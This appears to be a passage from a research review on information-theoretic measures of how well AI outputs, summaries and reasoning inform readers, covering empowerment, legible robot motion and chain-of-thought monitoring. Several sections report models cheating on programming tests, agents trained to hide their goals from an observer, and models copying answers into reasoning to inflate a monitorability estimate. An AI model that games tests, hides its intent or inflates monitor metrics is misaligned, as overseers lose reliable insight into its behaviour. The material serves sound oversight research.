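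Other researchers have come closer to asking about actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move without and then with explanations, and marked any explanation they thought contained made-up content. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked people without AI expertise to identify what had caused an agent to fail, and treated satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes. Hong and Roth's results support that separation, since people can feel much better informed without predicting much better.

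### When the reader is also the one acting

A person using a computer often both chooses the action and reads the result, as the robot does in the 2005 definition of empowerment. In *An information-theoretic account of human–computer interaction*, Trendafilov (2017) used empowerment to measure how much control an interface offers.

His simplest example is a window with an "OK" and a "Cancel" button. If each button always does what its label promises, empowerment is 1 bit. If each does the other's job one time in ten, it falls to 0.53 bits. (The thesis gives this second value in nats, but 0.53 is the value in bits.)

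In the main experiment on control, twelve people steered a car along a randomly moving road on a phone, using three actions: left, right and idle. Trendafilov added noise and delay to lower the calculated empowerment:

| Delay (steps) | Noise (standard deviation) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.06 |

When empowerment was higher, people spent less time off the road (a correlation of −0.47), felt less uncertain about where the car was (−0.55), and reported less frustration. The other objective measures, such as the number of errors, did not correlate significantly with empowerment.

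This is modest support for the measure, because with only three conditions, any number that ranked them in the same order, including a simple count of the disturbances, would have correlated similarly with time off the road. The size of the differences fits less well. Empowerment was about eight times higher with noise alone than with noise and delay, yet people performed about equally well in the two conditions. This may be because the delayed version showed a smoother predicted position, which Trendafilov suggests made it easier to keep the car in the safe zone. The calculation models the interface but not how well a person can read its display.

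*Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law* (Trendafilov and Polani, 2019) proposes that people plan arm movements to maximise empowerment. Fitts' law describes the trade-off between speed and accuracy when someone reaches for a target. Large muscle commands add noise, which lowers empowerment by making the effects of different commands harder to tell apart. In simulations of a 16-centimetre reach lasting 200 milliseconds, average empowerment ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 bits across four patterns of speeding up and slowing down.

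The simulations show that the idea is workable, but they used hypothetical noise levels and no human data. The two best movements were almost tied, at 0.94 and 0.93 bits, so it would be hard to predict from the theory which one a person would choose. Empowerment might help explain how people reach for something, but it was highest with the arm at rest, so something else must explain why they reach at all.

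### Outputs shaped for the reader

A sender can also make its behaviour easier to read. In robotics, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that people often treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The paper's experiments supported the claim that the two can conflict.

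*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses handwriting as a comparison. People write clearly for others but write in their habitual scrawl in a diary, so a friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl.

Their model assumes that the observer expects efficient movement. A path $\xi$ with cost $C[\xi]$, such as its length, has a probability proportional to $e^{-C[\xi]}$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal $G$ after the observer has seen the movement from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$:

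$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\propto P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G)$$

Suppose a robot's hand starts midway between two equally likely cups, both four units ahead, one a unit to the left and the other a unit to the right. In a simplified version of the model that counts only the shortest remaining path, a cup becomes less likely to be the goal the more the hand's movement so far has lengthened the total route to it.

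| Movement towards the right-hand cup | Total length | Probability of the right-hand cup when the hand is two units ahead | Reader's score at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.12 | 61% | 0.28 bits |
| Bent outwards to the right | 4.56 | 76% | 0.60 bits |

The bend makes the path 11% longer and less predictable, but it roughly doubles what this observer has learned halfway.

Because early recognition is the aim, legibility scores average the probability of the true goal $g^*$ over the whole movement and give the early part more weight. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the form

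$$\frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid\xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt},$$

where $f(t)$ is larger at the start. A movement that reveals its goal only on arrival therefore scores poorly, although the completed path identifies the goal perfectly.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's motion made it more legible only while the motion stayed within a certain distance of what people expected. Beyond that, people were confused and less confident about the robot's intent. Larger bends would have kept scoring higher under the model of the observer, so a sender that optimises against a model of its reader needs checks with real readers. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that the reader's attention also matters when people meet a robot in a hallway. Legibility also doesn't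 guarantee smooth cooperation. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people with jittery movements or sudden changes of plan.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did without a model of the observer. They trained an agent, Alice, to maximise

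$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]+\beta\,I(A;G\mid S),$$

where $G$ is her goal and $S$ is her current state. The added term is a close relative of goal revelation. A positive $\beta$ rewards her for revealing the goal through her actions, and a negative one rewards her for hiding it. If she steps left when the goal is on the left and right when it is on the right, the term is 1 bit in that state. If she steps up in both cases, it is 0.

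The goal was in one of the two top corners of a 5-by-5 grid. With a positive $\beta$, Alice moved towards the correct side from her first step. With a negative $\beta$, she went up as far as she could before turning, which hid the goal without making her path longer. A second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her, took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she hid it.

The researchers trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported the best one, so the result may not carry over to a person watching Alice for the first time. Strouse and colleagues note that the information term is only an upper bound on what Bob can infer, because he may be unable to decode everything Alice's behaviour reveals. If the term is zero, however, no reader can do better than chance from her actions alone, so the method is more dependable for hiding a goal than for revealing it.

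In another game, Alice could hide her goal by taking a longer route. Each of two doors had its own key, and the longer route led to a master key that opened both. When her training rewarded openness, she always took the shortest path, and Bob reached the door by the time she did in nearly every game. When it rewarded concealment, she learned to go for the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob reached the door by the time she did in far fewer than half the games.

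## Summaries and reasoning text as measured channels

Two studies have measured how much information a language model's text carries and checked what a second model could do with that text. In one, a small model summarises a document for a larger model. In the other, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a second model uses the reasoning to predict whether the answer will have some unwanted property.

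### A small model summarises for a larger one

Many AI research assistants have a small model condense long documents so that a larger model only has to read the summaries. He et al. treat the small model as a noisy channel that turns a document $X$ into a summary $Z$, which the larger model uses to answer a question $Q$. They measure the summary by $I(X;Z\mid Q)$, the information it gives about the document to someone who already knows the question.

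One of their test sets, LongHealth, contains invented medical records of more than 5,000 words each for 20 patients. The summariser received a record and a question, such as when the patient was first diagnosed with heart disease, and had to extract whatever was relevant without answering the question. The reader then answered from the summary alone.

A question that names the patient leaves no uncertainty about which record it refers to, so the conditional mutual information would be 0. The estimator avoids this by treating all 20 records as equally likely for every question. It measures how well the summary identifies the right record among the 20, so its estimate can't exceed $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits.

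The main comparison is between two Qwen-2.5 summarisers, with 1.5 billion (1.5B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. The 7B model was 1.6 times as accurate, judged by the reader's answers. Its summaries were 4.6 times as concise and carried 5.5 times as many bits per token. If these figures describe the same summaries, each 7B summary carried only about 1.2 times as much information in total, and the rest of the increase per token came from brevity. Because it wrote less, the 7B model needed only 1.3% more computation per summary on LongHealth.

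Using a larger summariser helped far more than using a larger reader. On LongHealth, the larger summariser raised accuracy by 60%, while replacing a 70B reader with a 405B one raised it by no more than 12%. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, the larger reader added no more than 1%. The comparison somewhat favours the summariser because a 70B reader is already large. Moving from a 1B reader to one between 8B and 70B did help. Larger readers also did consistently better in a separate test that required planning web searches and writing long reports. A modestly sized reader seems to be enough when it only has to find an answer in a short summary.

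On LongHealth, answers based on summaries from the best 7B and 8B summarisers were 4 percentage points more accurate than those GPT-4o gave from the full record. The improvement presumably comes from an increase in usable information, since the reader no longer has to search thousands of words.

### What the correlation of −0.84 relates

He and colleagues report a correlation of −0.84 between the mutual information of summaries and perplexity, which measures how much the correct answer to a question surprises a language model that has read the summary. Lower perplexity is better, so the negative correlation supports the measure. The experiment used only summaries of web pages, written by Llama models, and questions whose answers appeared in the pages. The paper's introduction describes the result more broadly, as linking bits per token to "downstream performance and perplexity", but the correlation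 involves neither bits per token nor accuracy.

The Llama summarisers came in only three sizes. Larger ones tend to carry more information and also give lower perplexity, so much of the correlation may reflect size.

To model accuracy, the researchers fitted curves in which the error rate falls towards a floor as bits per token increase. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and the Llama family again provides three sizes of summariser, so a close fit is weak evidence.

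Another of their experiments varied the requested summary length between three, six and nine sentences. Shorter summaries used fewer tokens, but accuracy and total mutual information hardly changed. Asking for brevity therefore raises the bits per token and saves money without improving the answers.

### Informative summaries that mislead

He and colleagues also sorted the summarisers' errors into three kinds:

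| Error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains a wrong answer | 36.3% | It dates a patient's heart disease to October 1995, but the record mentions a heart attack in 1989 |
| The summary contains no answer | 33.3% | It describes a hospital stay in 2020, but the question is about a heart procedure in 1995 |
| The summary leaves out details | 30.4% | It mentions "multiple metastases" without naming most of the affected organs |

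The summary of the 2020 hospital stay gives the dates, the operation and the drugs. Probably no other patient in the set has the same combination, so this summary could score close to the maximum of 4.3 bits while containing nothing relevant to the question.

The wrong date is worse because the reader repeated it as the answer. The mistake still helps identify the document, since October 1995 appears in the record as the date of other diagnoses. A summariser that always moved dates forward by six years would lose no information, like the line that inverts every digit, but a reader who trusted it would get every date wrong.

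Letting the reader ask follow-up questions may help recover details missing from a summary. When a 405B reader could question a 3B summariser over several rounds, mutual information rose in the second round but not in the third.

### How much reasoning text can help a reader

Anwar and colleagues study a model that receives a prompt $X$, writes reasoning $Z$ and then produces an output $O$. A reader sees the prompt and the reasoning and has to judge whether the output has some property $Y$. In one of their experiments, the output is a program, and $Y$ is whether it cheats by returning the expected answers to the visible tests without solving the problem.

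Reasoning can be useful even when the reader could look at the program, because real readers are limited and may find a plan in plain language easier to judge than code. Reasoning is also available before the model acts. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the output as with the reasoning, because $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output.

Let $\delta$ be the gain in accuracy that the reasoning makes possible. It is the accuracy of the best reader who sees both prompt and reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best reader who sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

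$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)},$$

with the information in nats. The proof has three steps:

1. Reading the reasoning changes the probabilities of the possible values of $Y$. The probability that the best guess is right can't rise by more than the sum of these changes, ignoring their signs.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this sum is at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the divergence between the new and old probabilities.
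3. The average of $D$ over all prompts and reasoning texts is $I(Y;Z\mid X)$. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, which gives the bound.

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about the property, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. The bound on the summed changes in probability is 20 points. No single value can account for more than half of that sum, because when one value becomes more probable, the others must become less probable by the same total.

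Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.12 bits, 90% takes 0.53, and 99% takes 0.92. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes almost as much additional information as going from 70% to 90%.

These are limits, and information about the property doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time. In a fifth of cases, its reasoning text raises a reader's estimate of the probability of cheating to 40%, and in the rest it lowers the estimate to 2.5%. The text carries 0.14 bits of information about cheating, but the best guess is always "no cheating", so accuracy stays at 90%. The text would still help someone who could inspect the suspicious fifth by hand, because that fifth contains 80% of the cheating.

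### Information about the output is not enough

Nobody can list every property that might matter, so Anwar and colleagues measure the information between the reasoning and the whole output. Two parts add up to it exactly:

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)+I(O;Z\mid X,Y)=I(O;Z\mid X)$$

The first part is what the reasoning reveals about the property, and the second is what it reveals about the output beyond the property. The identity follows from applying the chain rule to $I(O,Y;Z\mid X)$ in both orders. One order gives the left-hand side, and the other gives $I(O;Z\mid X)+I(Y;Z\mid O,X)$. The last term is 0 because someone who knows the prompt and the output learns nothing more about the property from the reasoning.

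Suppose a model writes four kinds of program equally often. Each is either honest or a cheat and uses either a loop or recursion (a function that calls itself).

| What the reasoning reveals | About the output (bits) | About cheating (bits) | About the rest (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop or recursion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest or cheating | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

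If the reasoning carries no information about the output, both parts are 0 and the reasoning can't help a reader detect anything. Information about the output is therefore necessary for detection, but it isn't sufficient, because in the second row all of it concerns the choice between a loop and recursion.

The identity also requires that the property belong to the output. A program's failure on a hidden test meets this requirement, but a model's intent to deceive does not, because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can produce the same program. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not cover such properties of the model.

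### Two ways for the reader to go wrong

Even if the reasoning contains what the reader needs, the reader may miss it. Anwar and colleagues split a reader's error into an information gap and an elicitation error.

The information gap arises when the reader misjudges which output will follow from the reasoning. Suppose a host writes "making Grandma's cake on Sunday" in a note. The note specifies the dessert, and anyone in the family would know which cake it is, but a guest with a nut allergy can't tell.

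Elicitation error happens when the reader misjudges whether an output has the property. Another guest knows that Grandma's cake is made of marzipan but doesn't realise that marzipan contains almonds. This guest predicts the dessert correctly but gets the allergy question wrong.

Each error is an average divergence between the right probabilities and the reader's. If the two add up to $\epsilon$ nats, the reader's accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ below that of the ideal reader. The errors need different remedies, since the first guest needs a clearer note or more background, and the second needs a list of foods that contain nuts.

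In the programming test, the reader was a small language model instructed to treat reasoning as suspicious if it didn't outline a detailed general solution. Removing this instruction reduced false alarms but made the reader miss more cheats, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

### Rewarding information during training

Training can make a model's reasoning text less informative about what the model does next. Anwar and colleagues tested whether adding the estimated mutual information between reasoning and output to the reward would prevent this.

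They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with an automatic checker that a model could exploit. The tasks were solving short programming problems, solving mathematics problems, and translating theorems into Lean, a formal language for proofs. For each task, they compared runs that used the information reward with runs that used only the other rewards.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides the two scales used to score the reasoning. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and legibility measures whether a person can follow it. A language model scores each from 0 to 4.

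| Task | Information reward | Coverage | Legibility | Model cheats | Reader is right | Right if the reader never reported cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 1.67 | 4.00 | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Programming | Yes | 2.60 | 3.99 | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Mathematics | No | 3.27 | 3.95 | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 3.33 | 3.95 | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Formal translation | No | 0.97 | 4.00 | 98% | 1% | 2% |
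| Formal translation | Yes | 2.47 | 4.00 | 26% | 51% | 74% |

Coverage improved substantially in programming and formal translation, but barely in mathematics, where it was already high. Legibility was always close to its maximum, even where coverage was below 1, so reasoning can be readable and still leave out most of what a reader would need. Emmons and colleagues designed the scales for correct solutions to hard problems, so scores for beginners' programming exercises and for cheating answers are less certain. Their coverage scale also doesn't measure whether the reasoning agrees with the output.

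With the information reward, the models cheated much less and solved more problems properly. In programming, for example, genuine solutions rose from 25% to 71%.

The reader's accuracy is harder to interpret. The last column of the table is 100% minus the cheating rate, which is the accuracy of always answering "no cheating". In the runs with the information reward, the reader beat this baseline by only about 1 percentage point in programming and did worse than it in the other two tasks. The theorem compares a reader with the best guess from the prompt alone. By that standard, these figures show no real gain from reading the text, and the high accuracy mostly reflects how rarely the models cheated.

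The rate of cheating also explains why the reader's accuracy differed so much between two other versions of the formal translation model. Their estimated information was nearly the same, at 0.018 and 0.019 nats, but the reader was right 81% of the time for the first and 16% for the second. The first model cheated in 6% of cases and the second in 85%, so a reader that seldom reports cheating will score well on the first and poorly on the second.

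The estimate also did not always track accuracy during training. Without the information reward, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93 in programming and 0.87 in mathematics. With the reward, it fell to 0.35 and 0.04. Anwar and colleagues see this as a sign that the reasoning stayed informative despite pressure to become less so. Another explanation is that accuracy had little room to vary once cheating was rare. In formal translation, the correlation was slightly negative without the reward and −0.42 with it.

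### Can a model inflate the estimate?

A model could raise the estimate by copying its output into its reasoning. In formal translation, the complete output appeared in the reasoning in 53% of cases with the information reward, and never in a model rewarded for correct translations. Much of this copying looks like drafting, since the copy usually began a little past the middle of the text and the model sometimes revised it. Removing copied passages left the reader's accuracy almost unchanged in all three tasks. This is only weak evidence that the copies didn't matter, because the text was barely helping the reader even before the removal.

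The researchers also trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it that the evaluator would reward reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. The estimate rose by a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064 nats, though the researchers don't consider this difference meaningful. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the measure in about 1% of cases.

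A more basic weakness is that the probabilities in the estimate come from the model that wrote the reasoning, so text that only this model can interpret counts in full. In a separate arithmetic test, the reader could not follow the reasoning from the run with by far the highest estimate. Anwar and colleagues suggest taking the probabilities from the reader instead, though they expect this to make estimation and training harder.

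### A separate stage of training

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used mutual information as the goal of a separate training stage, with no reward for solving the task or satisfying a reader. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning texts. It also limits how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given text, which discourages inventing a private code.

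One experiment started from a version of GPT-OSS-120B whose reasoning had been shortened and had become less complete. On difficult science questions, the geometric mean of coverage and legibility, on a 4-point scale, was 3.79 for the original model and 3.48 for the shortened version. The new training recovered 56.3% of this loss, or about 0.18 points, and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive here, so the result doesn't show that mutual information was essential.

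The programming experiment is stronger evidence, because it reports missed cheats and false alarms separately:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheats the reader detects | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs the reader wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Programs that genuinely solve the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |

Based on these averages, the reader was right about 80% of the time after training, compared with 73% for never reporting cheating. The information its verdict carried about cheating rose from almost nothing to about 0.12 bits. The reader still missed most of the cheats, but it detected only 3.9% of them when the researchers rewarded length instead and matched the average length of the reasoning.

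The training changed what the model did as well as what it disclosed. Anwar and colleagues swapped reasoning texts between the old and new versions of the model and found that the improvement in correct programs came mainly from the new reasoning. The old version could already turn such reasoning into correct code but had rarely produced such reasoning itself.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Summaries | Reasoning text |
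|---|---|---|
| Sender | Small model that has read a document | Model that reasons before it answers |
| Channel measured | From document to summary | From reasoning to output |
| Reader | Larger model answering a question | Second model looking for cheating |
| More information went with success | When the summariser was larger | During training without the information reward, in two of three tasks |
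| More information did not go with success | When shorter summaries raised the bits per token | In formal translation, and generally once training rewarded the measure |

The later study by Anwar and colleagues lists three ways reading a model's reasoning can fail. The text may omit necessary information, the reader may be unable to understand it, or the reader may judge wrongly even when the text is clear. Nearly two-thirds of the summarisers' errors were omissions. The remaining 36.3% don't fit the list well, because those summaries were clear and the reader understood them, but they were false.

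The identity for reasoning text also applies to summaries. If the document and the question determine the correct answer $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z\mid Q)=I(Y;Z\mid Q)+I(X;Z\mid Y,Q).$$

If a reader asks about a procedure in 1995, the answer counts toward the first term and the details of the 2020 hospital stay count toward the second. Someone who knows the reader's question in advance should therefore measure the first term directly, for instance by testing how well readers predict the answer. Both groups chose the total because they wanted a measure that works before anyone has specified the task, but the total can rise while the first term stays the same.

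## Influence, revealed goals and attained goals

So far, an AI system has acted and a person or program has read the result. A person can also give a command, which the AI system decides how to act on, and something happens as a result. The mutual information between her commands and later events then measures her influence, with the AI system as part of the channel. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove that people must have influence to reliably attain distinct goals, but can have a great deal of influence without attaining any.

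### From attained goals to empowerment

Suppose a person has one of $N$ goals, all equally likely as far as an observer knows, and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. Call the goal $G$, her actions $A$ and the resulting course of events $\xi$. Goal revelation, $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, is the average number of bits that someone who watches the events learns about her goal. It cannot exceed $\log_2 N$. The paper's main theorem places it in a chain:

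$$B(s)\;\le\;I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak E(s)$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $B$ is a lower bound calculated from how often people attain their goals, and $I(A\to\xi\mid s)$ is the directed information from actions to events. $\mathfrak E$ is the version of empowerment that lets the person react to events along the way.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour, could produce. The gap is often wide, since someone who pursues one of four goals never needs more than 2 bits of the channel's capacity.

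The middle inequality holds because a person's goal can affect events only through her actions, so events can carry information about the goal only through those actions. The difference between the two quantities is the influence her goal does not explain, such as the effects of slips and experiments. It is zero if her goal and what she has seen so far fully determine each action. Because her actions also respond to events, the ordinary data-processing inequality does not apply, and the proof needs directed information.

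For the floor, assume that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. An observer can then guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal she attained, and this guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts a rate of correct guesses into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. If people attain their goals with an average probability $c$ of at least $1/N$, the floor is

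$$B=\log_2 N-h(c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no question. With four goals, the floor is 2 bits if people always succeed, 1.37 bits if they succeed 90% of the time, and 0.64 bits at 70%. At 25%, which chance alone would achieve, it is 0.

### Aliasing and ambiguity

Events can leave a person's goal hidden because different goals lead to the same action or because different actions lead to the same outcome. Suppose a woman goes to a drinks machine with one of four equally likely goals, and an observer sees only which drink comes out. Two of the goals are coffee for herself and coffee for a colleague, and she presses the coffee button for either. The other two are tea and hot water, which have separate buttons, but the machine has run out of tea and gives hot water for both.

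Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the problem with the coffee aliasing, because different goals lead to the same behaviour. The problem with the tea is ambiguity, because different behaviours lead to the same events. If $Z$ is the behaviour that a goal leads to, the uncertainty about the goal splits exactly:

$$H(G\mid\xi,s)=H(G\mid Z,s)+H(Z\mid\xi,s)$$

Aliasing and ambiguity each hide half a bit here, so the drink reveals 1 of the 2 bits. Only the ambiguity does harm, because both people who wanted coffee got it but the one who wanted tea did not. So when one outcome can serve several goals, an outcome that reveals little about people's goals doesn't prove that they fail to get what they want.

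### Influence over things nobody wants

The paper proves with two examples that the chain does not hold in reverse. In the first, a person stands in a hall and wants to be in one of four rooms. The hall also has a board with seven switches that nobody cares about. At each of three steps, she can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot decides whether the doors work or the switches do.

If the robot locks the doors, she still has eight distinguishable options at each step: seven flips and doing nothing. Three steps allow $8^3=512$ courses of events, so her empowerment is 9 bits. But she is trying to get through a door, and nothing happens whichever door she tries, so revelation is 0 and she never reaches her room.

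If the robot opens the doors and disables the switches, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 possible sequences of events, or 3.70 bits. Revelation is 2 bits, and she always reaches her room. A robot that maximised her empowerment would still lock the doors, and adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

The example depends on empowerment being defined as a maximum. The directed information under her actual behaviour is 0 bits with the doors locked and 2 bits with them open, so a robot that maximised effective empowerment would open them. That could change if she gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random, because each flip would then carry almost 3 bits.

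### Commands with the wrong effects

The other example has two goals and two commands. Nine times out of ten, a command produces the outcome the person wants. Otherwise, the same error message appears for both commands. An observer learns her goal unless the error appears, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wiring so that each command produces the other outcome, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she asked for.

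| Interface | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Goal attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 9 | 0 | Never |
| Doors open, switches disabled | 3.70 | 2 | Always |
| Two commands, wired correctly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Two commands, swapped | 0.9 | 0.9 | Never |

This is the same as the chain that always swaps two methods, except that a person replaces the policy. The same thing happens with any number of goals if each goal's outcome is assigned to a different goal. A quantity that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal therefore cannot guarantee that anyone succeeds. The floor $B$ accounts for this pairing because the observer's guess depends on whether the events satisfied the goal, and the swap lowers $B$ from 0.53 bits to 0.

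The swap harms the person only until she notices it, because she can then give the opposite command and succeed 90% of the time. Swapped light switches are therefore a nuisance, but a user might never notice a swapped statistical method if she can't tell from the results which method ran.

### Noisy commands as a clue

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, ran into the same problem while designing interfaces for commands such as eye movements and hand gestures. They note that randomly rearranging the keys on a keyboard preserves the information from keys to typed characters, although the result would be hard to use. Their remedy relies on an assumption about people, who should give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface because they get confused or try one command after another. So they add the information between the current state $S$ and the command $X$, which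 falls when people respond inconsistently to the same situation:

$$I(S;X)+I(X;S'\mid S)=I(X;\,(S,S'))$$

Here $S'$ is the next state, and the right-hand side follows from the chain rule. If every key types a different character, the text before and after a keystroke identifies the key, so the total equals the entropy of the keystrokes, however confused the typist is. For given overall key frequencies, confusion raises the second term by exactly as much as it lowers the first. The remedy therefore should not work for the rearranged keyboard, unless confusion also makes people use fewer keys.

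In practice, higher mutual information usually went with better performance. Reddy and colleagues tested this on more than 540,000 time steps of recordings in which people typed by eye gaze, controlled a simulated robot arm or played a video game. The relationship held in four of the five sets of recordings, and the average rank correlation was 0.43.

In a further test, twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse whose movements the software rotated by a random angle. The software then searched for the angles with the highest mutual information. In less than 30 minutes, it usually settled either on a normal mouse or on one that moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction. People can learn to use a reversed mouse fairly easily, so both results count as successes, but mutual information did not reliably separate the right mapping from its opposite. Part of the measure's success may come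 from confused users getting stuck at the edges of the screen, where many different commands have the same effect.

The measure initially gave the wrong result for recordings of Lunar Lander, a game in which players try to land a spacecraft. An assistant was ignoring many of the players' commands to prevent crashes, which reduced their influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. The correlation between mutual information and success was strongly negative for the next time step and positive for the end of the game. Anyone who uses such a measure therefore has to know when users expect a command to take effect. Reddy and colleagues consider this the main limit on how generally their method applies.

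### How often the measures agree

The hall and the swapped commands are extreme cases. To study more typical cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each. In each state, a person had five possible goals and eight actions, and each action led to the five outcomes with random probabilities. She always took the action most likely to achieve her goal.

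On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1.687 remained because of ambiguity and 0.138 because of aliasing, so random outcomes caused most of the remaining uncertainty.

Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments. With 50 states, two unrelated measures would peak in the same one only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison with a coin flip understates the agreement. The misses were small, since the state with the highest revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Revelation and the floor agreed less often, in 41.8% of environments.

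The simulation favours empowerment, though, because it excludes both kinds of failure. Every outcome is one of the goals, so there are no equivalents of the useless switches. The person also knows what each action does, so no command can surprise her. Agreement fell as the number of goals and actions grew, and real software has far more of both.

### A measure for deployed systems

The floor $B$ depends on how often a person would attain goals she may never have pursued, which no log of real use can show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor that needs only two averages and allows goals to overlap:

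$$I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\ge\;p\log_2\frac{1}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}-h(p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of interactions in which the user's goal is met, and $h$ is the same entropy as in the formula for $B$. To get $q$, count how many of the $N$ candidate goals each interaction satisfies, intended or not, and divide the average by $N$. This is how often a goal picked at random would turn out to be satisfied. For ten candidate goals, some possible results are:

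| User's goal met ($p$) | Goals met per interaction | Met by chance ($q$) | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 15% | 1.51 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 15% | 0.49 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 15% | 0 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 15% | 0.23 |
| 100% | 10 | 100% | 0 |

A fall from 1.51 to 0.49 bits over several months would be a useful warning that users were losing control of a system. But the last two rows show that the floor needs to be read together with the two averages. A system that always withholds what the user wants gets 0.23 bits, because the refusal reveals something about the goal. That is more than the 0 bits for a system that satisfies every goal at once.

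The calculation also requires a record of what each user wanted. In the sessions where the user had ruled out Sobol indices, recording the Strategist's choice as the goal would have made every faithful Sobol run count as a success.

The paper recommends the floor for monitoring but warns against using it as a training reward, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. For example, a system with the values in the first row could stop providing anything the user had not asked for, which might cut the goals met per interaction from 1.5 to 0.8. The floor would rise from 1.51 to 2.22 bits, even though users would get what they wanted no more often than before. The LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also suggests that formal measures of empowerment could help track disempowerment without being suitable targets for an AI agent. It warns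 against treating heavy use of AI as a sign of lost power, since people who have AI write all their code may welcome the help.

### Assistants that raise the user's empowerment

Several research groups have nevertheless trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, because the assistant then does not have to guess what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) showed in a grid world that an assistant guessing wrong can be worse than no assistant. Four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the centre, and an assistant that did not know her goal could move the blocks.

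| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference typically failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this because a block next to her reduces her options, whatever she wants. It was slower because it cleared paths she didn't need. This is good evidence for using empowerment where goals are hard to guess, and goal inference where the list of goals is short and correct.

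Calculating empowerment was too slow for experiments with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the states that random actions lead to. This works only if noise is low and similar everywhere, because otherwise the assistant could raise the variance by making outcomes random. When people played Lunar Lander in a study, the assistant learned to stabilise the spacecraft and players succeeded more often.

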